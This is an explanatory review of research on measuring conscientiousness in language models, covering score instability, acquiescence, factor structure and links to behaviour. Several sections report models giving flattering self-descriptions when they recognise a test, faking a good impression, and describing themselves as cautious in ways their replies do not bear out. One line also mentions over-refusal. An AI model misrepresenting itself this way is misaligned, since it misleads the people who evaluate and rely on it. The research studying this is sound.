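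In the main experiment, each model answered the items one at a time, in 250 random orders, at a temperature of 0 and with its earlier answers visible. The order could affect the scores only through those earlier answers. The researchers discarded any run with an invalid response, so they didn't have to fill in missing answers, which was a problem in the 2024 workshop paper.

For each item, they calculated the standard deviation of the model's answers across runs. A model that answers 5 in nine of ten runs and 4 in the other has a standard deviation of 0.3 on that item. If it answers 4 in two of the ten runs and 5 in the rest, the standard deviation is 0.4.

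Larger models' scores varied less, but still varied. The preprint gives standard deviations above 0.4 for models with more than 400 billion parameters, and the version published in 2026 lowers that threshold to 0.3. The preprint also puts the average effect of reordering at 20% of the scale, while the published abstract mentions only "large shifts". The size comparisons mostly rest on 19 models with fewer than 50 billion parameters and four larger ones, so they are better evidence about differences among small models than about the largest systems.

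Conscientiousness rose with model size, as did the other socially desirable traits, while neuroticism and the three dark traits fell. The researchers show the conscientiousness scores only in a graph and pool the desirable traits in their significance test (*p* = .001), so it is unclear how much conscientiousness rose.

They also measured perplexity, which for a single answer is 1 divided by the probability the model gave it. An answer with a probability of .80 has a perplexity of 1.25. Perplexity had no significant relation to model size, so small models were apparently not much less certain of each answer than large ones, though the small models' answers changed more when the preceding items changed.

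Replacing human-centred items did not reduce the variation in scores. The adapted questionnaires produced significantly more variation than the originals in the preprint, but the difference was not significant in the published analysis. The researchers also wrote 100 paraphrases of each item. Paraphrasing produced more variation than shuffling in the four largest models. In the smaller models, it produced less variation than shuffling in the preprint, but the difference was not significant in the published version.

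### Reasoning, conversation history and personas

In the published version of *Persistent Instability in LLM's Personality Measurements*, asking models to reason before answering increased the variation in answers from Qwen 3, DeepSeek and Claude models, and GPT-OSS varied more at higher levels of reasoning effort. Perplexity usually fell at the same time. The researchers found that models produced different justifications in different runs and then gave answers to match. For example, a model might treat "is easily distracted" as a question about software, which cannot be distracted, in one run and as a question about losing track of long documents in another, and could confidently give a different answer each time.

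Seeing earlier answers made the 19 smaller models less consistent and the four larger ones more consistent, as in the workshop paper's single-item test. Every model could see its earlier answers in the main size comparison, so using separate conversations would probably have narrowed the gap in consistency between small and large models.

A model's description of itself can stay stable as a conversation goes on, even while what it writes matches that description less. In *Stable Personas* (2026), models held long conversations in an assigned persona. Their average self-ratings changed by at most 0.20 points between turns 6 and 18, but observers' ratings of the strongest personas fell by between 2.7 and 4.0 points, depending on the prompt format.

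The effect of a persona prompt on consistency depends on the persona. In PERSIST, models answering as a Buddhist monk varied less than they did as an assistant, and models answering as a person with schizophrenia varied more. The antisocial persona had no significant effect (*p* = .26), although the abstract says misaligned personas increased variation.

The group's earlier work suggested that larger models do not answer more consistently under every persona. *LLMs and Personalities* (Tosato, Hegazy and colleagues, 2024) found that they did so under most personas, but that the pattern varied by trait and persona. In their other workshop paper, Tosato and colleagues found that answers became steadily more consistent with size under the assistant persona but not under clinical personas, and that variation under the schizophrenia persona rose sharply in models of around 32 billion parameters.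 Larger models may be more consistent as the assistant partly because they learn that role well.

### Studies that found stable scores

Huang, Jiao and colleagues (2023) reached a more favourable conclusion in *Revisiting the Reliability of Psychological Scales on Large Language Models*. They gave the BFI to four models in every combination of five instructions, five wordings of the items, ten languages, five kinds of answer label and two orders of the answer options, for a total of 2,500 settings. They presented the items in random order in batches of 17 to 27 and set the temperature to 0.

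| Model | Mean conscientiousness | Standard deviation across settings | Outlying settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 4.15 | 0.39 | 3.1% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 4.50 | 0.80 | 5.6% |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 4.08 | 0.48 | 4.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4.19 | 0.67 | 4.4% |

The researchers focused on GPT-3.5 Turbo and judged its reliability satisfactory, partly because its scores varied less than scores vary between people (for conscientiousness, a standard deviation of 0.7). They also called GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini consistent, and Llama less consistent. But GPT-4 Turbo's conscientiousness scores varied more than Llama's, and they varied more across settings than scores vary between people.

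A few bad settings can produce a large standard deviation. Nearly all of GPT-3.5 Turbo's outliers came from Arabic or Chinese questionnaires with numbered options in descending order. The model may not have reliably matched each number to its meaning. If a model scored 4.7 in 94.4% of settings but reversed the scale in the other 5.6%, scoring 1.3, its mean would be 4.51 and its standard deviation 0.78, both close to GPT-4 Turbo's. Reversed scales can't fully explain GPT-4 Turbo's variation, though, because its extraversion scores varied just as much around an average near the midpoint, where reversing the scale changes little.

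Each change had a small effect on average. GPT-3.5 Turbo's average conscientiousness score was 0.16 higher when the answer options were listed in descending rather than ascending order. Each language's average was within 0.09 of the average for the others, and the largest such difference for a wording was 0.13. A rough calculation from these averages suggests that the five factors, taken separately, account for only about a tenth of the variance in the model's conscientiousness scores. Most of the rest must come from particular combinations of factors or from how the items were grouped into batches. A researcher who tests one change at a time could therefore miss nearly all of this variation.

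Huang and colleagues also retested GPT-3.5 Turbo every two weeks from September 2023 to January 2024, while OpenAI updated the model. Its conscientiousness score averaged 4.12 and ranged from 4.00 to 4.28. Neither extreme differed significantly from the average.

For *Assessing the nature of large language models*, Speed (2023) typed Big Five questions into ChatGPT on four dates in June and July 2023, after asking GPT-3.5 to pretend it was not an AI. Most scores varied noticeably, but neuroticism was 3.25 every time. It stayed at 3.25 even when she asked for a persona with negative traits and the individual answers changed. The neuroticism score was therefore stable, but it did not distinguish between opposite personas.

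Speed did not calculate a reliability coefficient, and a few hand-typed sessions are not enough to separate random variation from the effects of the pretence. *A Comparative Study of Large Language Models and Human Personality Traits* (2025) also reports that scores vary greatly when models repeat a test, and that three ways of expressing the same items give different results.

### Why the verdicts differ

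The findings disagree partly because the researchers measured different things. PERSIST mainly measures the variation in answers to single items, whereas Huang and colleagues measured the variation in the whole trait score, which averages nine items. If nine items each have a standard deviation of 0.3 and vary independently, their average has a standard deviation of only 0.1. If they all move together, it stays at 0.3. The largest models in PERSIST may therefore have had steadier conscientiousness scores than GPT-3.5 Turbo, whose score had a standard deviation of 0.39, even though PERSIST emphasises instability and Huang and colleagues emphasise reliability. Huang and colleagues also changed far more about the test than PERSIST did.

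The two sets of results on item order are compatible for a similar reason. In 100 of their settings, Huang and colleagues compared the original order, one fixed shuffle and 100 random shuffles. GPT-3.5 Turbo's average conscientiousness was 4.20, 4.19 and 4.16 respectively, with a standard deviation of 0.39 or 0.40. But these scores already varied widely because of the other settings. An independent order effect with a standard deviation of 0.1 would raise the total only from 0.39 to 0.40, so it could easily go undetected.

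The human standard deviation of 0.7 is also too generous a comparison, because it describes differences between people, while the question is how much one model varies. The corresponding quantity for people is measurement error, the variation expected in one person's score. With a reliability of .85, the average that Anglim and colleagues report for broad traits, it would be 0.7 × √(1 − .85), or about 0.27. All four models in the table varied more than that, though they were tested in ten languages and people are not.

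Recording only the most likely answer can make small changes look large. Suppose a new wording lowers the probability of a 5 from .52 to .48 and raises that of a 4 from .48 to .52. The most likely answer drops by a whole point, but the average over the probabilities drops by only 0.04. Huang and colleagues suggest that this kind of difference explains why Akshat Gupta and colleagues, who recorded the most likely response, found that GPT-3.5's personality changed with the instructions. PERSIST's main experiments used a temperature of 0, which eliminates random sampling but can also turn small shifts into whole-point changes.

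Cronbach's alpha can lead to yet another conclusion, because it depends on why the answers vary. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (2026) reports that, across 11 models, alpha for BFI conscientiousness averaged .69 when the researchers varied the models' settings and .82, the same as the human figure, when they varied the persona. Changing the persona makes scores on the items rise or fall together. Serapio-García and colleagues also varied the persona in the prompts that produced their alphas above .90.

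A questionnaire can give nearly the same scores each time it is repeated and still rank models differently when the question format changes. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) describes a new questionnaire, unrelated to the Big Five, on which scores from repeated runs correlated at .965 or higher. But when the researchers compared direct statements with scenarios meant to measure the same qualities, the two formats ranked the models in unrelated orders (an average correlation of −.067). A similar result for conscientiousness would mean that its apparent relation to size depended on how researchers asked about it.

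### Temperature

There is limited evidence that conscientiousness scores are fairly robust to temperature. Zacharopoulos and Kyriakoglou tested models with roughly 7 to 13 billion parameters at 21 temperatures from 0 to 2. Conscientiousness had a correlation of .16 with temperature, which was not statistically significant, compared with −.59 for neuroticism and .50 for extraversion. If the 21 temperatures provided 21 data points, the 95% confidence interval for conscientiousness would run from about −.29 to .55, so a moderate effect is still possible.

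An average score can also stay stable while individual answers vary. The researchers asked each item only once at each temperature, and responses became less stable above about 0.5. Someone comparing models at a high temperature would need to ask each item many times to get a precise average, even if the average hardly changed.

### How noise can look like a rise in conscientiousness

The spread of a model's answers gives some idea of how far random answering has pulled its score towards the midpoint. For example, a model might usually score 5 on every conscientiousness item after reverse-keying, but sometimes choose a number from 1 to 5 at random. If it chooses at random a fraction *p* of the time, its expected score is 5 − 2*p*. The variance is 2*p* + 4*p*(1 − *p*), where the first term comes from variation among the random answers and the second from switching between them and the usual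 answer.

| Imagined model | Random answers | Standard deviation per item | Average conscientiousness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 20% | 1.02 | 4.60 |
| Medium | 10% | 0.75 | 4.80 |
| Large | 2% | 0.34 | 4.96 |

The score rises by 0.36 from the small model to the large one, although all three models would give the same answers without the noise. Neuroticism would fall from 1.40 to 1.04 if their usual answers on that trait were all 1. PERSIST found the same overall pattern, with larger models varying less, scoring higher on desirable traits and scoring lower on undesirable ones. The researchers also raise the opposite possibility, that the ceiling on scores reduces the variation.

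However, noise can explain only a limited difference. If the medium model averaged 4.20 instead of 4.80 with the same variation, random answering would account for about 0.16 of the 0.76-point gap between it and the large model. The rest would have to come from something else, such as a less favourable usual answer. The correction for noise depends on how the answers vary. If the usual answer is 5, the top of the scale, noise can only lower the average, but if the usual answer is 4 and noise changes it to 3 and 5 equally often, the average stays the same.

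Researchers could separate the two explanations by asking models of different sizes to answer as a careless person. Random answers would pull the small models' scores up towards 3, so they would appear more conscientious than the large ones. If larger models scored higher both as the assistant and as the careless person, random answers could not explain the increase.

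## Answering habits that can pass for conscientiousness

A model can get a high, steady conscientiousness score without accurately reporting how it works. It might agree with statements regardless of their content (acquiescence) or choose whichever answer looks good (social desirability bias). The table applies the BFI scoring rule to three imagined models, each answering five forward-keyed and four reverse-keyed conscientiousness items.

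| Imagined model | Answer to forward items | Answer to reverse-keyed items | Score | Score if no item were reverse-keyed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agrees with everything | 4 | 4 | 3.11 | 4.00 |
| Always picks the flattering answer | 5 | 1 | 5.00 | 5.00 |
| Works carefully and reports it accurately | 5 | 1 | 5.00 | 5.00 |

The reverse-keyed items pull the agreeable model's score down almost to the midpoint, but they can't separate the flatterer from the careful model, because the two give identical answers. Suppose a model would score *t* without acquiescence, and acquiescence raises every answer by *b* points. Its forward items then average *t* + *b*, and its reverse-keyed items average *t* − *b* after scoring. If a share *p* of the items are reverse-keyed, the final score is *t* + *b*(1 − 2*p*). On the BFI, *p* is 4/9, so acquiescence that raises every answer by a whole point adds only 0.11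 to the score, compared with a whole point on a scale with no reverse-keyed items.

People may acquiesce, or agree with statements regardless of their content, because they are reluctant to contradict the apparent authority behind a questionnaire, according to *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025). The paper also criticises an earlier test of language models for adding "don't you agree" to its questions, because a "yes" to such a question is ambiguous. Pairs of opposite statements avoid this problem.

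### Flattering answers when a model recognises a test

In *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses*, Salecha, Ireland and colleagues (2024) tested whether models answer differently when they can tell they are taking a personality test. They gave eight models a 100-item Big Five questionnaire in batches of 1 to 20 items. Each batch went into a new session, so the model could not see earlier batches. A model that responded only to the content of each item would score the same at every batch size.

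GPT-4's scores became much more favourable in larger batches. The last column shows the change divided by the standard deviation of people's scores on that trait.

| Trait | One item per prompt | 20 items per prompt | Change in human standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conscientiousness | 3.25 | 4.20 | 1.42 |
| Openness | 3.31 | 4.09 | 1.40 |
| Agreeableness | 3.64 | 4.41 | 1.20 |
| Extraversion | 3.00 | 3.74 | 0.89 |
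| Neuroticism | 2.87 | 2.02 | −1.11 |

Conscientiousness changed the most. An increase of 1.42 standard deviations would take an average person above about 92% of other people. Paraphrasing the items, shuffling them and changing the temperature made little difference.

When the researchers showed five random items to GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3, the models recognised a personality survey more than 90% of the time. PaLM 2 did so 55% of the time and GPT-3.5 45%. When the researchers told GPT-4 that it was taking a Big Five survey, its answers were about as favourable as when it was shown five items at once, even when it saw only one.

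Acquiescence cannot explain the whole shift. GPT-4's scores moved an average of 0.76 points in the desirable direction when every item was forward-keyed, and 0.37 points when every item was reversed. If acquiescence raised the first figure as much as it lowered the second, social desirability would account for about 0.57 points, the average of the two. This estimate is rough, partly because the reversed items contained negations, which language models often handle badly.

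All eight models gave more favourable answers when they saw ten items together than when they saw one, but by very different amounts:

| Model | Average change over the five traits | In human standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.71 | 1.06 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.67 | 0.98 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.41 | 0.62 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.34 | 0.48 |
| text-davinci-002 | 0.26 | 0.37 |
| PaLM 2 | 0.26 | 0.36 |
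| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.22 | 0.29 |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.12 | 0.18 |

Salecha and colleagues conclude that larger and more recent models have more bias. Their evidence is stronger for recent models than for large ones. The biggest gap within a family is between Llama 2 and Llama 3, which both have 70 billion parameters. Claude 3 Haiku and Opus are the only pair from the same generation, so the evidence for an effect of size depends heavily on comparing those two.

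### What the answers have in common

Answering habits also affect which items rise and fall together. When people fill in the BFI-2, the 12 conscientiousness items mostly load on a separate dimension, with opposite signs for the forward and reverse-keyed items. The items for the other four traits group similarly.

In *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models*, Sühr, Samadi and colleagues (2023) looked for this pattern in GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 70B. They first measured what they call agree bias on a 50-item questionnaire. Agree bias is the average score on forward items minus the average score on reverse-keyed items, after the usual reversal. Someone who answers consistently gets about 0, and someone who answers 5 to every item gets 4.

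The average agree bias in an online sample of about a million people was close to 0. GPT-4 had an agree bias of 0.6, and GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 had 1.5. Agree bias equals 2*b* in the notation above, so GPT-3.5's and Llama 2's answers were about 0.75 points too high on every item. GPT-4's bias was larger than that of 89% of people, which is suggestive but not statistically significant.

The researchers then gave the BFI-2 to each model under 100 short personas, with and without its earlier answers in view. They also ran a version without personas, fixing the first answer and letting the model continue. No model produced the five blocks in any version. GPT-4 partly separated forward from reverse-keyed items, and Llama 2's answers in the version without personas fell into two groups instead of five.

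Their results also show why Cronbach's alpha is poor evidence that a trait exists. The table compares alpha with the comparative fit index, which measures how well an assumed structure reproduces the correlations between items. A value of 1 means a perfect fit, and researchers usually ask for at least .95. The figures for models come from the version in which the prompt included a persona and the model's earlier answers.

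| Respondents | Average alpha | Fit, one factor for each trait separately | Fit, all five traits together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | .94 | .49 | .32 |
| GPT-3.5 | .72 | .74 | .36 |
| GPT-4 | .92 | .78 | .58 |
| People | .87 | .79 | .71 |

Llama 2's answers had a higher alpha than people's and a far worse fit. The fit for people was also below .95, and on single traits GPT-4's was about the same as people's. But when the analysis allowed for three facets within each trait, the fit rose to .90 for people and fell to .55 for GPT-4. Adding a factor for acquiescence brings the fit of human data to a roughly acceptable level, but that analysis did not reach a solution for the models.

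Peereboom, Schwabe and Kleinberg (2024), in *Cognitive phantoms in LLMs through the lens of latent variables*, made a similar comparison with the HEXACO-60, a questionnaire that measures conscientiousness and five other traits with ten items each. They collected answers from 365 people in Britain and about 400 sets of answers from each of three GPT models at varying temperatures. The human answers formed a plausible structure, with an extra factor and a few stray items. In GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, the first factor consisted almost entirely of reverse-keyed items from different traits. They could not analyse GPT-4 Turbo's answers because it gave the same answer to some items every time.

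Changing levels of acquiescence would produce a factor made of reverse-keyed items. If a model is more inclined to agree in some runs than in others, its scored answers to all the reverse-keyed items will fall and rise together, whether the items are about untidiness or stubbornness. Peereboom and colleagues would have missed this pattern if they had looked only at total scores. For example, GPT-4's honesty scores correlated negatively with its scores for callous and entitled traits, as people's do, which could have been mistaken for evidence that the questionnaires worked.

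However, repeated runs of one model are a harsh test of the Big Five structure, because the five factors describe differences between people. One person who took a questionnaire 400 times would probably not reproduce them either. Serapio-García and colleagues, who got better factor results from two large models, argue that they did not need to check the structure as long as the scores passed their tests of reliability and validity. But flattering answers could pass many of those tests if the amount of flattery varied from prompt to prompt.

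Comparisons between models do not recover the Big Five reliably either. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* found five factors in questions about typical chatbot behaviour, but none correlated significantly with a BFI trait after correction for multiple tests. One, a broad "good assistant" factor, drew on 11 of the 12 kinds of behaviour in the questionnaire and could reflect favourable self-description in general. *The Artificial Personality Model* (2026) found no interpretable structure in conversational agents' answers to a short form of the BFI-2. When the analysis imposed five factors, the first mixed items from four traits.

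### Separating the trait from the answering habit

*Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact* (Meyer, Garcia and Wulff, 2026) provides the most direct evidence about differences between models. The researchers treated each of 56 instruction-tuned models as one respondent. Of these, 46 were open models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters, and 10 were proprietary models from the Claude, GPT, Gemini, Qwen and Grok families. Each model answered the 300-item IPIP-NEO without a persona, one item per conversation, and the open models did so without random sampling. The researchers compared the answers with those of 20,993 people. They also gave the models 24 measures of risk-taking that 1,507 people had completed, including questionnaires and choices between gambles.

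Their method divides each respondent's answers into the two quantities introduced above, the trait *t* and a response bias *b*. Here *b* can also be negative, for a model that tends to disagree or to pick low numbers. If *F* is the average answer to forward items and *R* is the average answer to reverse-keyed items before reversal, then on a five-point scale:

$$t = 3 + \frac{F - R}{2}, \qquad b = \frac{F + R}{2} - 3$$

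A model that averages 4.2 on forward items and 2.6 on reverse-keyed items has a trait score of 3.8 and a response bias of 0.4. The imagined model that answers 4 to everything has a trait score of 3 and a bias of 1. The one that always gives the most flattering answer has a trait score of 5 and a bias of 0. Meyer and colleagues acknowledge that their method counts social desirability as part of the trait.

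Across many respondents, *F* and *R* correlate negatively if respondents differ mainly in conscientiousness, because those who agree that they are thorough disagree that they are careless. If they differ mainly in how readily they choose high numbers, *F* and *R* rise together and the correlation is positive. For conscientiousness, the correlation *r* was −.74 in people and +.64 in models. Ignoring noise, the share of the variance due to this response bias is (1 + *r*)/2, which gives 13% for people and 82% for models. Across the five traits, the share was 9–16% in people and 81–90% in models.

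Five models gave the same number for every item, but excluding them lowered the correlation for conscientiousness only to +.57. Some models were biased towards high answers and others towards low ones, so acquiescence describes only part of the pattern, and a general eagerness to please does not explain it well.

The paper's title overstates what this result shows about balanced questionnaires. Response bias accounts for 82% of the systematic differences in how models answer the conscientiousness items, but scoring a balanced questionnaire removes most of that bias. On the IPIP-NEO, between 40% and 60% of the items for each trait are reverse-keyed, so at most a fifth of the bias (*b*) remains in the final score. If the variances of response bias and trait are in the ratio 82 to 18, bias would account for at most about 15% of the variance in final conscientiousness scores. On a questionnaire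 with only forward-keyed items, it would account for 82%.

### Balanced questionnaires and apparent reliability

Meyer and colleagues use the term response orthogonality for the proportion of items on which the trait and response bias push the answer in opposite directions. In a questionnaire, these are the reverse-keyed items. In a series of gambles, researchers can get the same opposition by labelling the risky option A in some gambles and B in others. A model that tends to choose the risky option will then switch letters, which distinguishes it from one that tends to answer B regardless of content.

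Among models, a test's proportion of reverse-keyed items almost completely predicted how reliable the test appeared. Across the 29 measures, that proportion had a correlation of −.95 with the average correlation between items. On tests with few or no reverse-keyed items, alpha reached .85 to .96, which a psychologist would normally accept as good. On balanced tests, the items had almost no correlation with one another, and one gambling task had an alpha of −.52. In people, the corresponding correlation was −.41, and answers remained consistent on balanced tests. The pattern in models held under ten ways of presenting the items and reading the answers, including when earlier items stayed in view.

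This result need not conflict with the high alphas that Serapio-García and colleagues obtained from a balanced inventory, because they varied the persona within one model rather than comparing models in their default characters.

The choice of items can therefore change a model's apparent personality. The imagined model that answers 4 to everything scores 4 on a forward-only test of conscientiousness and 2 on a reverse-only test. Meyer and colleagues made the same comparison with real models and found that all 56 had less stable profiles than the average person. The average size of a model's bias ranged from 0.15 to 0.99, compared with 0.09 for the average person, and was larger in open models (0.48) than in proprietary ones (0.23). The human figure somewhat understates the bias of individual people, because averaging thousands of them cancels out opposite leanings towards agreeing and disagreeing,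 whereas each model is measured separately.

The proprietary models did better when compared with individual people, and their typical response bias on conscientiousness matched the human median. Among the 46 open models, the size of the bias fell only slightly as parameter counts rose, with correlations between −.14 and −.25 depending on the trait. None was statistically significant, but in a sample this small only correlations of about .29 or stronger would be. More capable models therefore seem to have less response bias, although the evidence from parameter counts alone is weak.

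Acquiescence is therefore a poor explanation for the higher BFI conscientiousness that Tosato and colleagues found in larger models. If smaller models agreed too readily, their scores would be slightly too high, which would make the difference look smaller. Even a full point of acquiescence would change a BFI score by only 0.11. Social desirability could have a much larger effect.

### How flattery could create a correlation with capability

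A more capable model is better at recognising a personality test and working out which answers make an assistant look good. If it then chooses those answers more often, its conscientiousness score rises even if its work is no more careful. Reverse-keyed items do not reveal this, and the questionnaire can appear more reliable for more capable models because consistently flattering answers agree more closely with one another.

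The effect on a comparison between models could be large. Imagine a group of models whose scores without flattery have a standard deviation of 0.3 and are unrelated to capability. Suppose flattery adds an amount that rises exactly in step with capability and has a standard deviation of 0.4. The correlation between measured conscientiousness and capability would be:

$$\frac{0.4}{\sqrt{0.3^2 + 0.4^2}} = .80$$

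If the flattery had a standard deviation of only 0.1, the correlation would still be .32. Answering habits alone would produce both figures.

The method of testing could make a newer model look more conscientious than an older one. When the Llama models were given ten items at once instead of one, Llama 3's scores became 0.67 points more favourable on average, and Llama 2's only 0.12. If two models with those shifts had the same conscientiousness score on single items, the newer one would score 0.55 points higher in batches of ten.

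It is less clear whether flattery still increases with capability. *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs* (Okada, Furukawa and Bunji, 2026) tested nine newer models, three sizes each of GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 and Claude 4.5. The models answered as 50 invented people with known Big Five profiles, once when told to be honest and once when told to make the best possible impression. The researchers measured how far the second instruction moved each trait score in the desirable direction.

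On ordinary rating scales, every model's scores shifted significantly on all five traits, about as much as people's scores do when they are told to fake. The researchers then arranged the same 60 statements into 30 pairs. The two statements in each pair described different traits, and GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had rated them almost equally desirable. A model had to say which statement was more accurate and by how much, but neither choice would make it look much better. With these pairs, only 4 of the 45 shifts were still significant. The scores still followed the intended profiles fairly well, though usually less closely than the ratings did.

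Okada and colleagues found no consistent relation between the size of these shifts and a model's size relative to others in its family. Some smaller models faked little when the statements were in pairs, and some larger ones still shifted their answers in both formats. This weakens the case that self-flattery generally increases with model size. But the models were told to fake, and a model that fakes well on request may not flatter itself unprompted, so the experiment doesn't settle the question for models answering without that instruction.

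An older test also gives mixed results. *Personality testing of Large Language Models* (2023) includes an impression management scale. People average 3.41 on it for exaggerating their competence, while GPT-3 scored 3.25, GPT-3.5 4.05, GPT-4 3.75 and GPT-4o 4.45. The GPT scores rose overall but fell between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and Llama 3 scored higher than all four, at 4.60.

If capable models simply flattered themselves more, all their desirable traits should rise together. In PERSIST they did, which is consistent with flattery, though also with smaller models' noisier answers. Three generations of OpenAI models give a different picture. *Effects of personality steering on cooperative behavior in large language model agents* gave each of them the BFI 20 times:

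| Trait | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4o | GPT-5 | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conscientiousness | 4.06 | 4.12 | 4.69 | 3.55 |
| Agreeableness | 4.24 | 4.27 | 4.27 | 3.66 |
| Openness | 4.58 | 4.68 | 4.69 | 3.98 |
| Extraversion | 3.78 | 3.15 | 3.10 | 3.18 |
| Neuroticism | 1.96 | 1.98 | 2.11 | 3.04 |

Between GPT-4o and GPT-5, conscientiousness rose by 0.57 points while the other traits hardly changed. Openness had little room to rise, but agreeableness had almost as much room as conscientiousness and did not change. A general increase in flattery does not fit these figures. OpenAI may have trained GPT-5 specifically to be a more careful assistant or to portray one.

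### Could the flattering answers be true?

Instruction tuning might make a model more careful as well as teach it to call itself careful, since developers can reward both. If it did both, the model's flattering answers would also be accurate. Statistically controlling for social desirability would then remove part of the real trait, and the correlation with capability in the example above would be partly genuine.

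The batch experiment does not rule this out. GPT-4's conscientiousness score of 3.25 on single items might be accurate, but it might also come from noncommittal answers to isolated statements that do not obviously apply to software. Several items together, or an explicit mention of a personality survey, could lead the model to answer as its usual assistant character, which might be just as careful as it claims. The experiment shows that the setting strongly affects the score, but not which setting gives the more accurate score.

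Other results suggest that training can change self-descriptions without changing conduct to match. The review *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025) describes research in which models avoided reporting less desirable values, such as hedonism, when asked directly but revealed them under indirect prompts. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, models' ratings of their own caution correlated at −.14 with people's ratings of how cautious the models' replies were. The paper suggests that training may favour cautious self-descriptions especially strongly. But caution about ambiguous requests is only one part of conscientiousness, and a model can refuse too much without being thorough.

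A more basic objection is that the Big Five may not apply to language models at all. In *LLMs Aren't Human*, Zierahn, Cachero and colleagues (2026) take six criteria from definitions of human personality: a trait should come from within the individual, stay fairly stable over time, show up consistently across situations, distinguish individuals, influence behaviour, and usefully summarise that behaviour. After reviewing the research on models, they conclude that none of the six is fully met, and they recommend testing how models behave in particular tasks instead of asking whether they are conscientious.

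Some of these criteria are stronger objections to the questionnaires than to the idea that a model can be careful. The researchers argue that models do not differ enough from one another, because most describe themselves in the same desirable way. But conscientiousness would also fail that criterion if every model really were careful. Items about tidiness make little sense for a model, but a model can still skip a check or abandon a task halfway through.

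Zierahn and colleagues accept that models may have stable characteristics, and suggest that how strictly a model follows instructions could be one. Meyer and colleagues also warn against concluding too early that models lack dispositions. Models could therefore still be conscientious, in the sense of working carefully and dependably, even though the inventories fail to measure this. Evidence for it would have to come from how they carry out tasks.

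## Whether self-descriptions predict what models do

A conscientiousness questionnaire would help people choose between language models if models with higher self-ratings also behaved more carefully. Testing this directly requires comparing models, but much of the evidence comes from repeated runs of single models, which show whether a model behaves more carefully in the runs where its self-rating is higher.

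### Self-ratings before and after instruction tuning

In *The Personality Illusion* (2025), Han, Kocielnik and colleagues first looked at questionnaire answers alone. They gave the BFI and the Self-Regulation Questionnaire, which asks about self-control and pursuing goals, to six base models with 1.5 billion to 8 billion parameters and to their instruction-tuned versions. Each model answered every item 27 times, three times for each combination of three short system prompts (such as "You are a helpful assistant") and three temperatures.

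The researchers then used the trait scores to predict whether a set of answers came from a base model or a tuned one. Higher openness, higher agreeableness and lower neuroticism all predicted a tuned model. The coefficient for conscientiousness was −0.61, which was not statistically significant (*p* = .089). This coefficient means that a score one standard deviation higher multiplies the odds of a tuned model by *e*^−0.61, or about 0.54, if the other scores stay the same.

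The last condition matters because Serapio-García and colleagues and Zierahn and colleagues both found that tuning raises conscientiousness scores. If tuning raises several desirable traits together, openness and agreeableness may already identify the tuned models, leaving conscientiousness with little to add. Han and colleagues describe their coefficients as differences between base and tuned models, measured in standard deviations, but this regression does not measure those differences, so little can be learned from it about how much tuning changed conscientiousness.

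Tuning had a clearer effect on consistency. Conscientiousness scores varied significantly less in the tuned models and were more strongly related to self-regulation scores. Psychologists would consider both results good signs in a new questionnaire, and these results made the tuned models better candidates for testing whether the scores predict behaviour.

### Four tasks from psychology experiments

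For that test, the researchers added six larger tuned models: Llama 3.3 70B, Llama 3.1 405B, Qwen2.5 72B, Qwen3-235B, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o. All 12 models did four tasks adapted from experiments on people. One task gave two measures, making five in total. The last column lists what the researchers expected of a conscientious respondent, based on studies of people.

| Task | What the model did | Measure | Expected with high conscientiousness |
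|---|---|---|---|
| Card game | Chose how many of 32 face-down cards to turn over, knowing that a bad card costs points and ends the game | Number of cards | Fewer |
| Word sorting | Assigned words such as "peace" and "violence" to one of two social groups | Strength of stereotyped pairings | Weaker |
| Factual questions | Gave a one-word answer and rated its confidence from 0 to 10 | Overconfidence | Less |
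| Factual questions, second step | Saw its answer again and gave a new confidence rating | Inconsistency between the ratings | Less |
| Moral dilemmas | Answered yes or no, then saw a user argue for the opposite | How often it switched | Unclear |

The factual questions come closest to testing conscientiousness. Half of them included invented names or things, so a careful respondent had reason to consider what it knew before claiming to be certain. But overconfidence is the gap between confidence and accuracy, so it depends on knowledge as well as care. Two models that always report a confidence of 8 would differ in overconfidence if one of them knew more of the answers.

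The card game involves some deliberation, but the model only has to choose one number. Bias and conformity are less closely related to conscientiousness. None of the tasks requires the model to organise, check or finish a long piece of work, so they cannot show whether a model is persistent or orderly.

### How often the links matched those in people

Han and colleagues tested whether each model's self-rated traits predicted its behaviour across prompts, temperatures and repetitions. About 24% of the links between a trait and a measure of behaviour were statistically significant. Of those, 52% ran in the direction found in people, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Conscientiousness did no better than the other traits, with 27% of its links significant and half of those in the human direction.

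If self-ratings and behaviour were unrelated, only about 5% of the links should reach the usual threshold for significance. The higher figure suggests that the two varied together in some models, perhaps because a change of prompt or temperature affected both. But a higher conscientiousness rating in one run did not generally predict whether the model would be more cautious or less.

The researchers also analyzed the models together. The table gives the coefficients for conscientiousness. Each is in the units of its own measure, so only the signs can be compared between rows. An asterisk marks a result with *p* below .05.

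| Measure | Expected sign | All 12 models | Six small models | Six large models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cards turned over | − | 0.76 | −0.31 | 3.54 |
| Stereotyping | − | −0.05 | −0.07 | −0.04 |
| Overconfidence | − | 3.75* | 4.40* | 2.21 |
| Inconsistent confidence | − | 1.17 | 0.08 | −0.79 |
| Switching to the user's view | unclear | −6.42* | −9.54* | −1.16 |

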